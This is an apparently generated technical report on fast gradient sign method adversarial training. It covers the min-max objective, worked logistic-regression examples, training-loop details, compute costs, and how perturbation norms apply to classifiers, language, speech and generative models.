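# Fast gradient sign method adversarial training for generative and sequence models

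## Generative and sequence models, and what it means to perturb their inputs

Fast gradient sign method (FGSM) adversarial training trains a neural network on inputs with small changes chosen to increase the network's error. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it for image classifiers. Researchers have since applied it to generative models, which learn to produce new data such as images or text, and to sequence models, which process or produce ordered items such as words or slices of audio. Language models belong to both groups.

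Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), where x is the input and y the correct answer. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives the effect of a small change in each weight, and the optimiser steps in the opposite direction. Perturbation instead uses the gradient of the same loss with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. This gradient gives the effect of a small change in each pixel or audio sample, and a small step along it increases the loss. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, works for both, so a single perturbation takes roughly one extra forward and backward pass through the network.

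Logistic regression is a simple example of how training updates differ from input perturbations. The model scores an input x by the product w·x, the label y is +1 or −1, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). If s is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, the gradient with respect to the weights is −y·s·x, a multiple of the input. The gradient with respect to the input is −y·s·w, a multiple of the weights, so a perturbation along it reveals which features the model relies on. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry of the input gradient and moves each entry of x by ε in that direction.

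### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of such training as one optimisation problem:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the data and δ is the perturbation. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change to one input, no larger than ε, that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that make the average of those worst losses small. If the loss is small at the true inner maximum for an input, no permitted perturbation of that input will fool the model.

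That guarantee depends on finding the maximum, which is intractable to do exactly for a deep network. Every practical method therefore uses a perturbation that is easier to compute. The loss at that perturbation is at most the true maximum, so a low adversarial loss during training may mean that the model is robust or only that the search was poor. This ambiguity causes much of the trouble with single-step methods.

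Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem to justify the outer step. The theorem says that the weight gradient taken at the inner maximiser gives a descent direction for the whole problem, provided that the loss is continuously differentiable. Networks built from rectified linear units break this condition, and the search finds the maximiser only approximately. The practical argument is therefore empirical, based on the steady fall in their image classifiers' adversarial loss during this training.

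The size of δ depends on the norm used to measure it, so interpreting a value of ε requires knowing both the norm and the units of the input. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any one entry, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes. An image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. If every pixel moves by 0.25, the L∞ norm is 0.25 and the L2 norm is 7. An L2 budget of 0.25, spread evenly, would move each pixel by less than 0.01.

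The usual stronger search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at the clean input or at a random point within ε of it. PGD takes a small step that raises the loss, recomputes the input gradient at the new point, and repeats. If a step goes beyond ε, PGD moves back to the nearest permitted point.

Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with seven PGD steps of size 2 inside an L∞ limit of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. It classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Under the same limit, its accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. Reports of robust accuracy therefore need to state the attack as well as the perturbation size.

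### The losses of the main model families

In image classification, the correct label stays the same when the image changes slightly. In several of the models below, the target is the input itself or something computed from it, so the correct output for a perturbed input is less obvious.

**Language models.** A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each token given those before it. The probability of the whole text is the product of these probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that product. *Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual training procedure, teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the true earlier tokens rather than its own guesses. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model whose target translation is the French sentence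 "Ils regardent." The decoder, which writes the translation, receives a start marker, "Ils", "regardent" and the full stop as input. Its targets are "Ils", "regardent", the full stop and an end marker, which is the same sequence shifted by one place.

Tokens are discrete, so they cannot change by a small amount. Their embeddings can, because an embedding is the vector of real numbers by which the model represents a token. Under teacher forcing, almost every token is both the target of one prediction and an input to later ones. A perturbation changes the token's vector as an input but leaves the target the same. It does damage if it lowers the probability of the correct next token or, when the model's task is to classify a text, causes a wrong label.

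During generation, unlike in training, the model reads its own earlier output, and Lamb and colleagues note that small errors can compound as the sequence moves away from anything seen in training. Adversarial training under teacher forcing perturbs a correct history, so the training loss cannot show whether it also helps when the history contains the model's own mistakes.

**Speech recognition.** The input x is a recording, the target y is its transcript, and the loss is the negative log probability of y given x. Some recognisers predict the transcript token by token and are trained with teacher forcing. Others use connectionist temporal classification, which sums the probabilities of all alignments between the transcript and the audio. The waveform and the frequency features computed from it are continuous, so a gradient step can be applied directly to either. The perturbation does damage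 if it makes the recogniser produce a wrong transcript.

**Generative adversarial networks.** A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks. The generator G turns random noise z into a sample, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that a sample is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, defined the game as

min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

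Training alternates between one or more updates to D and a single update to G. Early on, D assigns the generator's crude samples probabilities so near zero that the second term gives G almost no gradient, so the same paper recommends training G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. In the ideal game, the generator reproduces the data distribution and D outputs one half everywhere, but real networks are not guaranteed to reach this result. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the problem is nonconvex in the generator's weights and nonconcave in the discriminator's, so the classical conditions for global convergence do not hold.

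One can perturb the real or generated images that enter the discriminator, or the noise that enters the generator. The immediate harm is that the discriminator mistakes real images for fakes or fakes for real images. But practitioners usually discard the discriminator after training, so the harm that ultimately matters is worse or less varied output from the generator.

**Variational autoencoders.** Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced a model with an encoder, which maps an input x to a probability distribution over a short code z, and a decoder, which maps a code back to data. The loss has two terms:

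KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) − E[log p(x|z)]

A variational autoencoder's loss has two terms. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed prior, usually a standard Gaussian. The second is the reconstruction error. The code is continuous, and so is the input if it is an image. A damaging perturbation shifts the code far enough that the decoder returns a noticeably different image. Because the input is also the training target, whoever designs the adversarial training must choose whether the decoder should reproduce the clean image or the perturbed one.

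**Diffusion models.** A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, mix a clean image x₀ with Gaussian noise n at a randomly chosen level t:

x_t = √ā_t · x₀ + √(1 − ā_t) · n

The factor ā_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over 1,000 levels. The network predicts the noise n from x_t and t, and the loss is the squared distance between the predicted and true noise. (The paper writes the noise as ε, but this report uses ε only for perturbation size.) To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each level.

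Given x_t, the noise and the clean image determine each other, so *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats noise prediction and clean-image prediction as equivalent. But they don't always train equally well. Ho and colleagues got worse samples from clean-image prediction in early experiments. The clean image and the noisy image are both continuous. A perturbation does damage by making the noise estimate wrong, which matters because sampling feeds each estimate into the next step. The training target needs even more care here than in an autoencoder, because changing x_t also changes the noise that separates it from x₀.

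An attacker can control only some of these continuous quantities. They can control the waveform played to a speech recogniser, but normally cannot change the half-denoised images inside a diffusion sampler. Typing a prompt gives them control over the tokens but not the embeddings. Training against changes in such internal quantities may still help, but it does not correspond directly to an attack that an outsider could carry out.

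Learning to model the data does not protect a network by itself, either. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that can also classify digits. It misclassified 0.88% of clean MNIST images and 97.5% of adversarial ones at an L∞ perturbation size of 0.25. This result covers only one early model on a classification task, and they left open whether another form of generative training would help.

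### Measures of clean performance

Three measures recur, and for all of them lower is better.

- Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token; a value of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among 20 tokens.
- Word error rate is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.
- Fréchet inception distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced, is the distance between two Gaussians fitted to the features that an image-recognition network extracts from real and from generated images.

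FID depends on which real images the generated images are compared with. Ho and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model scored 3.17 against the training set and 5.24 against the test set, so small differences in FID between papers deserve some suspicion.

### Two meanings of "adversarial training"

The GAN literature also uses "adversarial training" for the contest between generator and discriminator. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) warns of this overlap in its glossary. Both procedures involve a minimum and a maximum, but they have different opponents. A GAN's opponent is a second network whose weights persist from one update to the next, while the opponent in the sense used here is a perturbation that the training procedure computes afresh for each input and then discards.

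The term "adversarial training" is also ambiguous for sequence models. Professor Forcing, a method from Lamb and colleagues, trains a recurrent network against a discriminator that is trained to distinguish the network's behaviour under teacher forcing from its behaviour in free generation. This is adversarial training in the GAN sense, with no worst-case perturbation of the input. A GAN can undergo both kinds of adversarial training at once if its discriminator receives perturbed images.

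### Resistance to attack and better generalisation

People use the method for two purposes: to keep a model working when someone deliberately alters its input, and to improve generalisation, its performance on new, unaltered data. For generalisation, the perturbations act as a regulariser (a constraint that discourages overfitting). Goodfellow and colleagues reported progress on both with MNIST classifiers. Adversarial training lowered one network's clean test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network trained the same way misclassified 17.9% of FGSM inputs, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of model without adversarial training.

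Generalisation and robustness do not always improve together. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues became more resistant to PGD, but its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) applies the same min-max objective to text and notes that earlier work had often found an apparent conflict between generalisation and robustness.

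In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) perturbed word embeddings and proposed the method exclusively as regularisation, not as a defence against attacks. They reasoned that a perturbed embedding does not correspond to any word, and that an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer.

In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) found that training sentiment classifiers on altered text, or augmenting the data beforehand, improved robustness more than perturbing the embeddings did, while perturbing the embeddings significantly improved generalisation. Their embedding methods took several gradient steps, whereas FGSM takes one, and they tested only classifiers, so the results may not apply to single-step training of models that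 generate text. They do suggest that a better score on clean text is weak evidence that a model will withstand attacks that change the words in its input.

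## The gradient sign step and Goodfellow's mixed loss

The inner maximum of the min-max objective is intractable for a deep network, but it is easy for a linear function. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore replaced the loss with its linear approximation around the clean input and maximised that instead. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a small perturbation δ,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ

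The first term on the right is fixed, so the attacker only has to make g·δ = g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ as large as possible. An L∞ limit lets each δᵢ take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the other entries do, so the attacker can maximise the sum term by term. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way the entry adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. Putting the entries together gives the FGSM step:

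δ = ε · sign(g)

The linearised loss rises by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g.

FGSM uses the sign of the gradient because it limits the perturbation's L∞ norm. Under an L2 limit, changing one entry more leaves less room to change the others, so the best perturbation, ε · g / ‖g‖₂, changes the entries with the largest gradients most. Under an L∞ limit, each entry can change by up to ε regardless of the others, so FGSM changes a pixel that barely affects the loss by as much as one that affects it strongly.

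For a real network, the linear approximation is accurate only near x. If the loss curves substantially between x and x + δ, the step may produce a much lower loss than the worst permitted input would.

### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the method along with an explanation of why networks are so easy to fool. A linear unit computes w·x, so adding a perturbation δ to its input changes the output by w·δ. If the L∞ norm of δ can be at most ε, the choice δ = ε · sign(w) increases the output as much as possible. When w has n entries with average magnitude m, the increase is εmn, which grows in proportion to n even though the L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε.

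With n = 784 pixels, an average weight magnitude of m = 0.05 and ε = 0.25, the aligned perturbation changes the output by 9.8. If each pixel instead moves by 0.25 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel. The typical change in the output is then εm√n, or 0.35, if the weights all have the same magnitude. The aligned perturbation is therefore 28 times as effective.

Digital images often store only 8 bits per pixel, so a classifier should ignore changes smaller than the storage format can record. In their best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues altered a picture of a panda using ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest of those 8 bits. The image classifier GoogLeNet labeled the altered picture "gibbon", although it still shows a panda.

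Designers try to keep deep networks close to linear because that makes them easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues point to rectified linear units, maxout units (which output the largest of several linear functions) and LSTMs, the recurrent networks once standard for text and speech. They expected a perturbation that is optimal for a linear model to cause errors in these networks too. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, FGSM caused a shallow softmax classifier to misclassify 99.9% of test images, and a maxout network's wrong answers had an average confidence of 97.6%. A shift of 0.25 is large for a photograph, but MNIST pixels mostly encode ink or no ink, and people can still read the digits.

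These error rates fit the linear explanation but do not prove it, since a loss that curves upwards along the step would also produce them. Goodfellow and colleagues found more direct evidence when they plotted a maxout network's class scores for one image as they varied ε. The scores followed noticeably straight segments.

### A worked example

The gradient sign step is exact for logistic regression. As an example with three inputs, let w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = 0, x = (1, 0, 1), y = 1 and ε = 0.25.

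The margin, y(w·x + b), is 2.5, and the clean loss is log(1 + exp(−2.5)) = 0.079. The model assigns the wrong label a probability of 0.076, so the input gradient is −0.076 times w, or (−0.152, 0.076, −0.038), and its sign is (−1, 1, −1). The step moves x to (0.75, 0.25, 0.75). The margin falls by ε‖w‖₁ = 0.25 × 3.5 = 0.875, to 1.625, and the loss rises to 0.180. Weighting the clean and perturbed losses equally gives a mixed loss of (0.079 + 0.180) / 2 = 0.129.

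The linear approximation underestimates the loss at the perturbed point, predicting only 0.145, because the logistic loss curves upwards. The step is still the best choice, because the loss depends on x only through the margin and no other permitted perturbation reduces the margin further.

Because the worst case has a closed form, one can write the adversarial loss for any label without computing a gradient. With softplus(z) = log(1 + exp(z)), it is

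softplus( ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b) )

The formula printed in the original paper is softplus( y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b) ), which agrees with this only when y = 1. When y = −1, it subtracts the penalty instead of adding it. If the label in the example were −1, the clean loss would be 2.579 and the true worst-case loss 3.409, but the printed formula would give 1.805. Training with the printed formula would therefore reward the model for being easy to perturb on examples where y = −1.

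The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss, but the adversarial penalty is inside the softplus. Its gradient with respect to ‖w‖₁ is therefore ε multiplied by the probability of error at the perturbed point, which in the example is 0.25 × 0.165, or about 0.04. This gradient shrinks towards zero as the model's margin grows, whereas weight decay with coefficient 0.25 has a gradient of 0.25 at any margin. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the practical effect in maxout networks on MNIST. Adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25, but L1 decay on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at more than 5% error on its training data. Smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but did not improve generalisation.

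The fading penalty helps only models that can reach a wide margin, which linear classifiers often can't. If a model already underfits, adversarial training will make it underfit more. A linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to tell 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM images at ε = 0.25. They concluded that adversarial training clearly makes sense only for models with at least one hidden layer, which can in principle stay constant around each training point and still separate the classes.

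### The mixed loss

For deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a weighted sum of the loss on the clean input and the loss on its perturbed copy:

L_mixed = α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x + ε · sign(g), y)

Setting α = 1 gives ordinary training, and α = 0 gives training on perturbed inputs alone. The training procedure recomputes the perturbation at every update, using the current weights. Earlier work on adversarial training used L-BFGS, an optimisation routine, to find each perturbed input, but the routine was so slow that it limited experimentation.

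Goodfellow and colleagues used α = 0.5 throughout. It was their first guess, and because it worked they did not search for a better value, so there is little evidence for the 0.5 that many later recipes copy. *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used α = 0.2 for classifiers of digits and small photographs. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) dropped the clean term and added a random start.

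In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) controlled the balance differently when they trained classifiers on more than a million ImageNet photographs. They perturbed 16 of the 32 images in each batch and gave each perturbed image a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for each clean image, so clean images account for about 77% of the total weight. Each image appears only once per batch, either clean or perturbed, whereas the original loss uses both versions of every image.

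They also varied the number of perturbed images. Their perturbation was a sign step towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, so it did not use the true label. The accuracies below are for the full-sized model, with a test perturbation of 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

| Perturbed images in a batch of 32 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 29.7% |
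| 4 | 78.3% | 65.8% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| 32 | 76.3% | 75.8% |

Perturbing a small share of the training images provided most of the resistance to this single-step attack. Perturbing the whole batch instead of half lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points and added almost no resistance. This favours keeping a clean term in the loss, at least for large image classifiers facing the kind of attack they trained on.

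### The training loop

One update with the mixed loss looks like this:

```
for each minibatch (x, y):
    loss_clean = L(θ, x, y)                       # first forward pass
    g = gradient of loss_clean w.r.t. x           # backward pass to the input
    x_adv = clip(x + ε · sign(g), 0, 1)           # keep values in the valid range
    x_adv = detach(x_adv)                         # treat as fixed data
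    loss_adv = L(θ, x_adv, y)                     # second forward pass
    loss_mixed = α · loss_clean + (1 − α) · loss_adv
    h = gradient of loss_mixed w.r.t. θ           # backward passes to the weights
    θ = θ − learning_rate · h                     # or another optimiser's step
```

The original formula has no clipping, but clipping is now routine for images. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, gives the step with clipping and still includes FGSM training as a baseline. Clipping can undo much of the perturbation. In the logistic example with the label changed to −1, the step would move x from (1, 0, 1) to (1.25, −0.25, 1.25), and clipping to the range 0 to 1 would move it back. The same happens to any black or white pixel whose gradient points out of range. Embeddings have no fixed valid range, so text models usually omit clipping.

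The units of ε also matter, because most image pipelines subtract a mean from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation before the network receives the image. *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), the official PyTorch tutorial, reverses this scaling, adds the step, clips the result to the range 0 to 1, and scales the image again. The standard deviation for MNIST is 0.3081, so adding 0.25 directly to the scaled image would move the actual pixels by only 0.077.

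Another easy mistake is to let weight gradients from computing the perturbation carry over into the training update. PyTorch's usual backward call computes gradients for the weights as well as the input, and it adds them to any gradients already stored. This does no harm in Inkawhich's code, which only attacks a finished model. A training loop must either clear the weight gradients after computing the perturbation or request only the input gradient. Otherwise the update contains an extra copy of the clean gradient, and a nominal α of 0.5 gives the clean loss three times the weight of the adversarial loss.

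### Counting the passes

*Make Some Noise* (2022) and Wong and colleagues both estimate that the extra forward and backward pass doubles the computation per update when training uses only perturbed inputs.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates the compute in finer detail. A backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes if it computes weight gradients, and about as much as one if it computes only the input gradient. If a forward pass is 1 unit, an ordinary update takes 3 units. Training on perturbed inputs alone takes 5, for two forward passes, one input gradient and one weight gradient. The mixed loss also needs a weight gradient for the clean batch, which brings the total to 7.

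One of those units is avoidable because, as Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, a single backward pass can return both the weight gradient and the input gradient. If the program keeps the clean weight gradient from the pass that produces the perturbation and multiplies it by α, the mixed loss takes 6 units, twice as many as an ordinary update.

A multi-step attack computes a new gradient at every step. Shafahi and colleagues estimate that training with K steps of PGD takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, their ordinary training took 780 minutes and training with seven steps took 5,418, a factor of 6.9. The K + 1 rule gives 8 and the finer unit count gives 5.7, so counting passes is a reasonable but inexact guide. The extra computation makes a single step attractive, especially for larger models.

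### Why no gradient flows through the sign

In principle, the weights affect the adversarial loss in two ways. They change the network's response to a given perturbed input, and they change the perturbation itself, because it is computed from the network's gradient. The second effect passes through the sign function, whose derivative is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined. A tiny change in the weights almost never flips a sign, so the perturbation stays the same.

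The detach line therefore doesn't change the FGSM update, but it saves memory and computation, since without it a program might try to differentiate through the first backward pass. The drawback of this update, according to Goodfellow and colleagues, is that the model can't anticipate how the attack will respond when the weights change. They also tried perturbations that vary smoothly with the weights, such as adding the scaled gradient itself, which let training take that response into account. These improved generalisation much less, which they suggested may be because the network can resist them more easily.

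The L2 gradient step varies smoothly with the weights, so detaching it changes the update. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) faced the same choice of whether to detach the perturbation in a related method, virtual adversarial training (VAT). VAT searches for the perturbation within an L2 limit that most changes the model's predicted distribution, so it needs no labels. They found that the derivative of the perturbation with respect to the weights fluctuated so much that including it spoiled the regularisation, and that ignoring it gave better generalisation. Their experiments used small classifiers, but detaching the perturbation is also common for text.

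### Dropout and batch normalisation

The two forward passes should use the same network, and two common layers get in the way of this.

Dropout switches off a random set of units in each forward pass during training. If the two passes drop different units, training computes a perturbation for one network and applies it to another, where it will usually do less damage. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem for language models trained with several gradient steps on the embeddings, and recommends dropping the same units throughout. The same argument applies to the two passes of a single-step method.

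The alternative is to turn dropout off while computing the perturbation, so that the attack targets the full network used after training. But the clean loss still needs a forward pass with dropout on, so the program can no longer reuse the first pass, and the update rises from 6 units to 8 by the unit counts above. Some practitioners remove dropout altogether. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that removing dropout, label smoothing (which softens the target labels) or both lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 to 0.5 points and raised accuracy on perturbed images by 1 to 1.5 points.

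Batch normalisation rescales each internal feature using its mean and variance. During training, it computes these from the current batch and also updates running averages for use at test time. An extra pass to compute a perturbation therefore changes the running averages if the network is in training mode. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) recommends evaluation mode for that pass, which uses the running averages without updating them. In one pair of otherwise identical image classifiers, this raised clean accuracy from 84.50% to 85.17%, while accuracy against ten-step PGD barely changed, from 54.60% to 54.58%. These classifiers were trained against a multi-step attack, where every intermediate image affects the averages in training mode. A single-step method without a random start runs its extra pass on the clean batch, so the distortion is probably smaller.

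Clean and perturbed inputs can have different feature statistics, which matters for batch normalisation. Kurakin and colleagues found it important to put both kinds of image in the same batch before each weight update. The loop above processes them in separate passes, so if the network uses batch normalisation, the loop may need to join the two sets and compute the mixed loss in one pass. Even then, the running averages used at test time may not match the batch statistics. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) reports that the batch variance still differed from the running variance in some channels late in adversarial training, a gap that usually closes in ordinary training.

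Most current language models avoid these difficulties because they use layer normalisation or a similar method, which computes statistics separately for each token. Dropout is still a concern when training uses it.

### The MNIST experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the mixed loss on a version of MNIST in which the network receives no information about how the pixels are arranged. The clean error fell from 0.94% to 0.84% for a maxout network with 240 units per layer that already used dropout. This is a difference of ten images in a test set of 10,000, which is weak evidence on its own because random variation in such a count is about that large.

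They then enlarged the network to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had a test error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, five runs from different random seeds gave 0.77% four times and 0.83% once, an average of 0.782%, which is a more convincing improvement. That average was the best published for the task at the time, although Goodfellow and colleagues noted that it was statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% of other researchers' deep Boltzmann machine, fine-tuned with dropout.

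The larger network also needed a different stopping rule. The original rule ended training once the error on clean validation images hadn't fallen for 100 epochs. With adversarial training, that error became nearly flat while the error on FGSM versions of the validation images was still changing. Goodfellow and colleagues used the FGSM error to choose the number of epochs, then retrained on all 60,000 training images. The new rule selects for resistance to the attack used in training, so it can't detect a model that resists only FGSM.

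Miyato and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own networks, which used rectified linear units and batch normalisation. They tuned each method on validation data and averaged over ten seeds. Ordinary training gave a clean test error of 1.11%, and adversarial training with the sign step gave 0.788%, very close to the original result. The L2 gradient step did better, at 0.708%, and VAT reached 0.637%. Training with random perturbations alone gave 0.843%. In these experiments, most of the improvement in clean performance came from training on perturbed images of some kind, and the adversarial direction contributed a smaller part. But the random perturbations had to be larger, and Miyato and colleagues searched L2 sizes from 5 to 15 for them, compared with 1 to 3 for the adversarial ones.

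The direction of the perturbation matters far more for resistance to attack. Adversarial training cut the error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. As controls, Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size, which gave no real protection. The error on FGSM images was 86.2% when the noise moved every pixel by either +ε or −ε at random, and 90.4% when it drew each pixel's change uniformly from between −ε and ε.

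Random noise has an expected effect of zero on any linear unit because its pushes cancel on average, so a noisy image is often no harder than a clean one, and sometimes easier. Goodfellow and colleagues compare FGSM to a search for the hardest examples among all the noisy versions of an image. Similarly, Kurakin and colleagues found on ImageNet that networks trained with either of two kinds of random noise were slightly less accurate on FGSM images than an ordinary network.

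The adversarially trained MNIST network was still far from secure. When it misclassified an FGSM image, its average confidence was 81.4%. It misclassified 19.6% of images with perturbations computed on an ordinary network, slightly more than the 17.9% it misclassified when the perturbations came from its own gradient. Normally an attack should work better with the target model's own gradient than with another model's, so the network's gradient may have become a less reliable guide to its weaknesses. A similar FGSM-trained digit classifier from Li and colleagues correctly classified 94.9% of FGSM images but only 6.1% of images from PGD, a stronger attack.

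All of these networks received the perturbation at the input, which Goodfellow and colleagues usually found better than perturbing hidden layers.

### A generative model under the same attack

The same paper tested the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM) to examine the hypothesis that a classifier is easy to fool because it learns only the boundaries between classes. A model that also learns what real data look like might recognise a perturbed image as unnatural and be confident only on real images.

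The MP-DBM learns to predict any subset of its variables, including the label, from the others. It suited the test because its procedure for inferring the label is differentiable, which makes it possible to compute an input gradient, and because it classifies digits well on its own. Many other generative models of the time needed a separate, non-generative classifier on top, and a successful attack might have exploited only that classifier. The MP-DBM still misclassified 97.5% of FGSM images at ε = 0.25.

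The result shows only that generative training is not enough to make a model robust. The paper's closing summary states more generally that models of the input distribution are not resistant to adversarial examples. A result from one model on one dataset can't support that claim, and the main text is worded more carefully.

Goodfellow and colleagues did find a model with the low confidence that the hypothesis predicted. It was a shallow radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near particular points. The network misclassified 55.4% of FGSM images at the same ε, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. This low confidence came from the shape of the units, not from generative training. Such units also handle little variation in the input and generalise poorly.

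The MP-DBM had no adversarial training, so the experiment did not test whether the mixed loss would have protected it. A perturbation that changes the label a model infers may or may not spoil the images it generates, which matters for later GANs, autoencoders and diffusion models because they are usually built only to generate.

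## Perturbation size and the cost in clean performance

The perturbation size ε largely determines whether adversarial training acts as mild regularisation or greatly reduces accuracy on clean data. A value of ε has no meaning without a norm and units. For example, the ε of 0.007 for the panda picture is in GoogLeNet's numerical range, and on a scale from 0 to 1 the same step is 1/255, or about 0.004. For CIFAR-10, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.1 on preprocessed images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so the perturbation moved each entry by about a fifth of a standard deviation. At that size, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of the perturbed test images.

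### Converting between norms

If a sign step moves each of d entries by ε, its L2 length is ε√d, so it grows with the size of the input even when ε stays the same.

| Input | Entries (d) | ε per entry | L2 length of the sign step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit, 28×28 | 784 | 0.25 | 7.00 |
| CIFAR-10 image, 32×32 in colour | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet image, 224×224 in colour | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 |
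| 20 tokens with 768-dimensional embeddings | 15,360 | 0.01 | 1.24 |

The image rows use pixel values from 0 to 1. Embeddings have their own scale, so the last row can't show whether a text perturbation is stronger or weaker than an image perturbation.

An L2 budget of ε allows a change of ε/√d in every one of an input's d entries. The usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which allows about 2.3/255 per entry if the attacker spreads the change evenly. The attacker could instead change a single colour value by half its range. An L∞ limit of 8/255 forbids that but allows larger even changes, so neither limit is always stricter than the other.

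Confusing the two norms can make a small perturbation look large. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) compares CIFAR-10 training at an L∞ size of 8/255 with training at an L2 size of 32/255. Although 32/255 is four times 8/255, it is an L2 length of only 0.125, about one fourteenth of the sign step's length of 1.74. Any difference in how the two classifiers behave may therefore be due to the size of the perturbation as much as to the norm.

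### Sign steps and L2 steps on uneven gradients

The two kinds of step also point in different directions. Mehouachi and Jabari give the angle between them as

cos(angle) = ‖g‖₁ / (‖g‖₂ · √d)

where g is the input gradient. If every entry of g has the same magnitude, the cosine is 1 and the steps coincide. If the entries follow a Gaussian distribution, the angle is about 37 degrees. It approaches 90 degrees when a few entries hold nearly all of the gradient.

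If a gradient has one entry of 1 and 99 entries of 0.01, the sign step moves every coordinate by ε. An L2 step of the same length moves the coordinate with the large gradient by almost 10ε and each of the others by about 0.1ε. The angle between the steps is 79 degrees, and the L2 step raises the linearised loss five times as much.

Text often produces gradients like this because one or two words may determine a review's label. Neither kind of step changes entries whose gradient is exactly zero, such as those of padding tokens that the model ignores.

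Mehouachi and Jabari also define a family of steps between these two:

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1)

Setting q = 2 gives the L2 step, and q = 1 gives the sign step. To prevent catastrophic overfitting, q is chosen based on how uneven the gradient is.

### How a model can outgrow ε

A perturbation of fixed size matters less when the vector is larger. Pixels have a fixed range, but training can enlarge a network's hidden activations and embeddings.

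Suppose a hidden vector h feeds a linear unit that computes w·h. If training multiplies h by 10 and divides w by 10, the output stays the same, but the largest change that a perturbation of h can cause, ε‖w‖₁, falls to a tenth of what it was. In the logistic regression example, where the sign step cut the margin by 0.875, the same rescaling would shrink that reduction to 0.0875. The adversarial loss falls, but the model responds to a real change in its input just as it did before.

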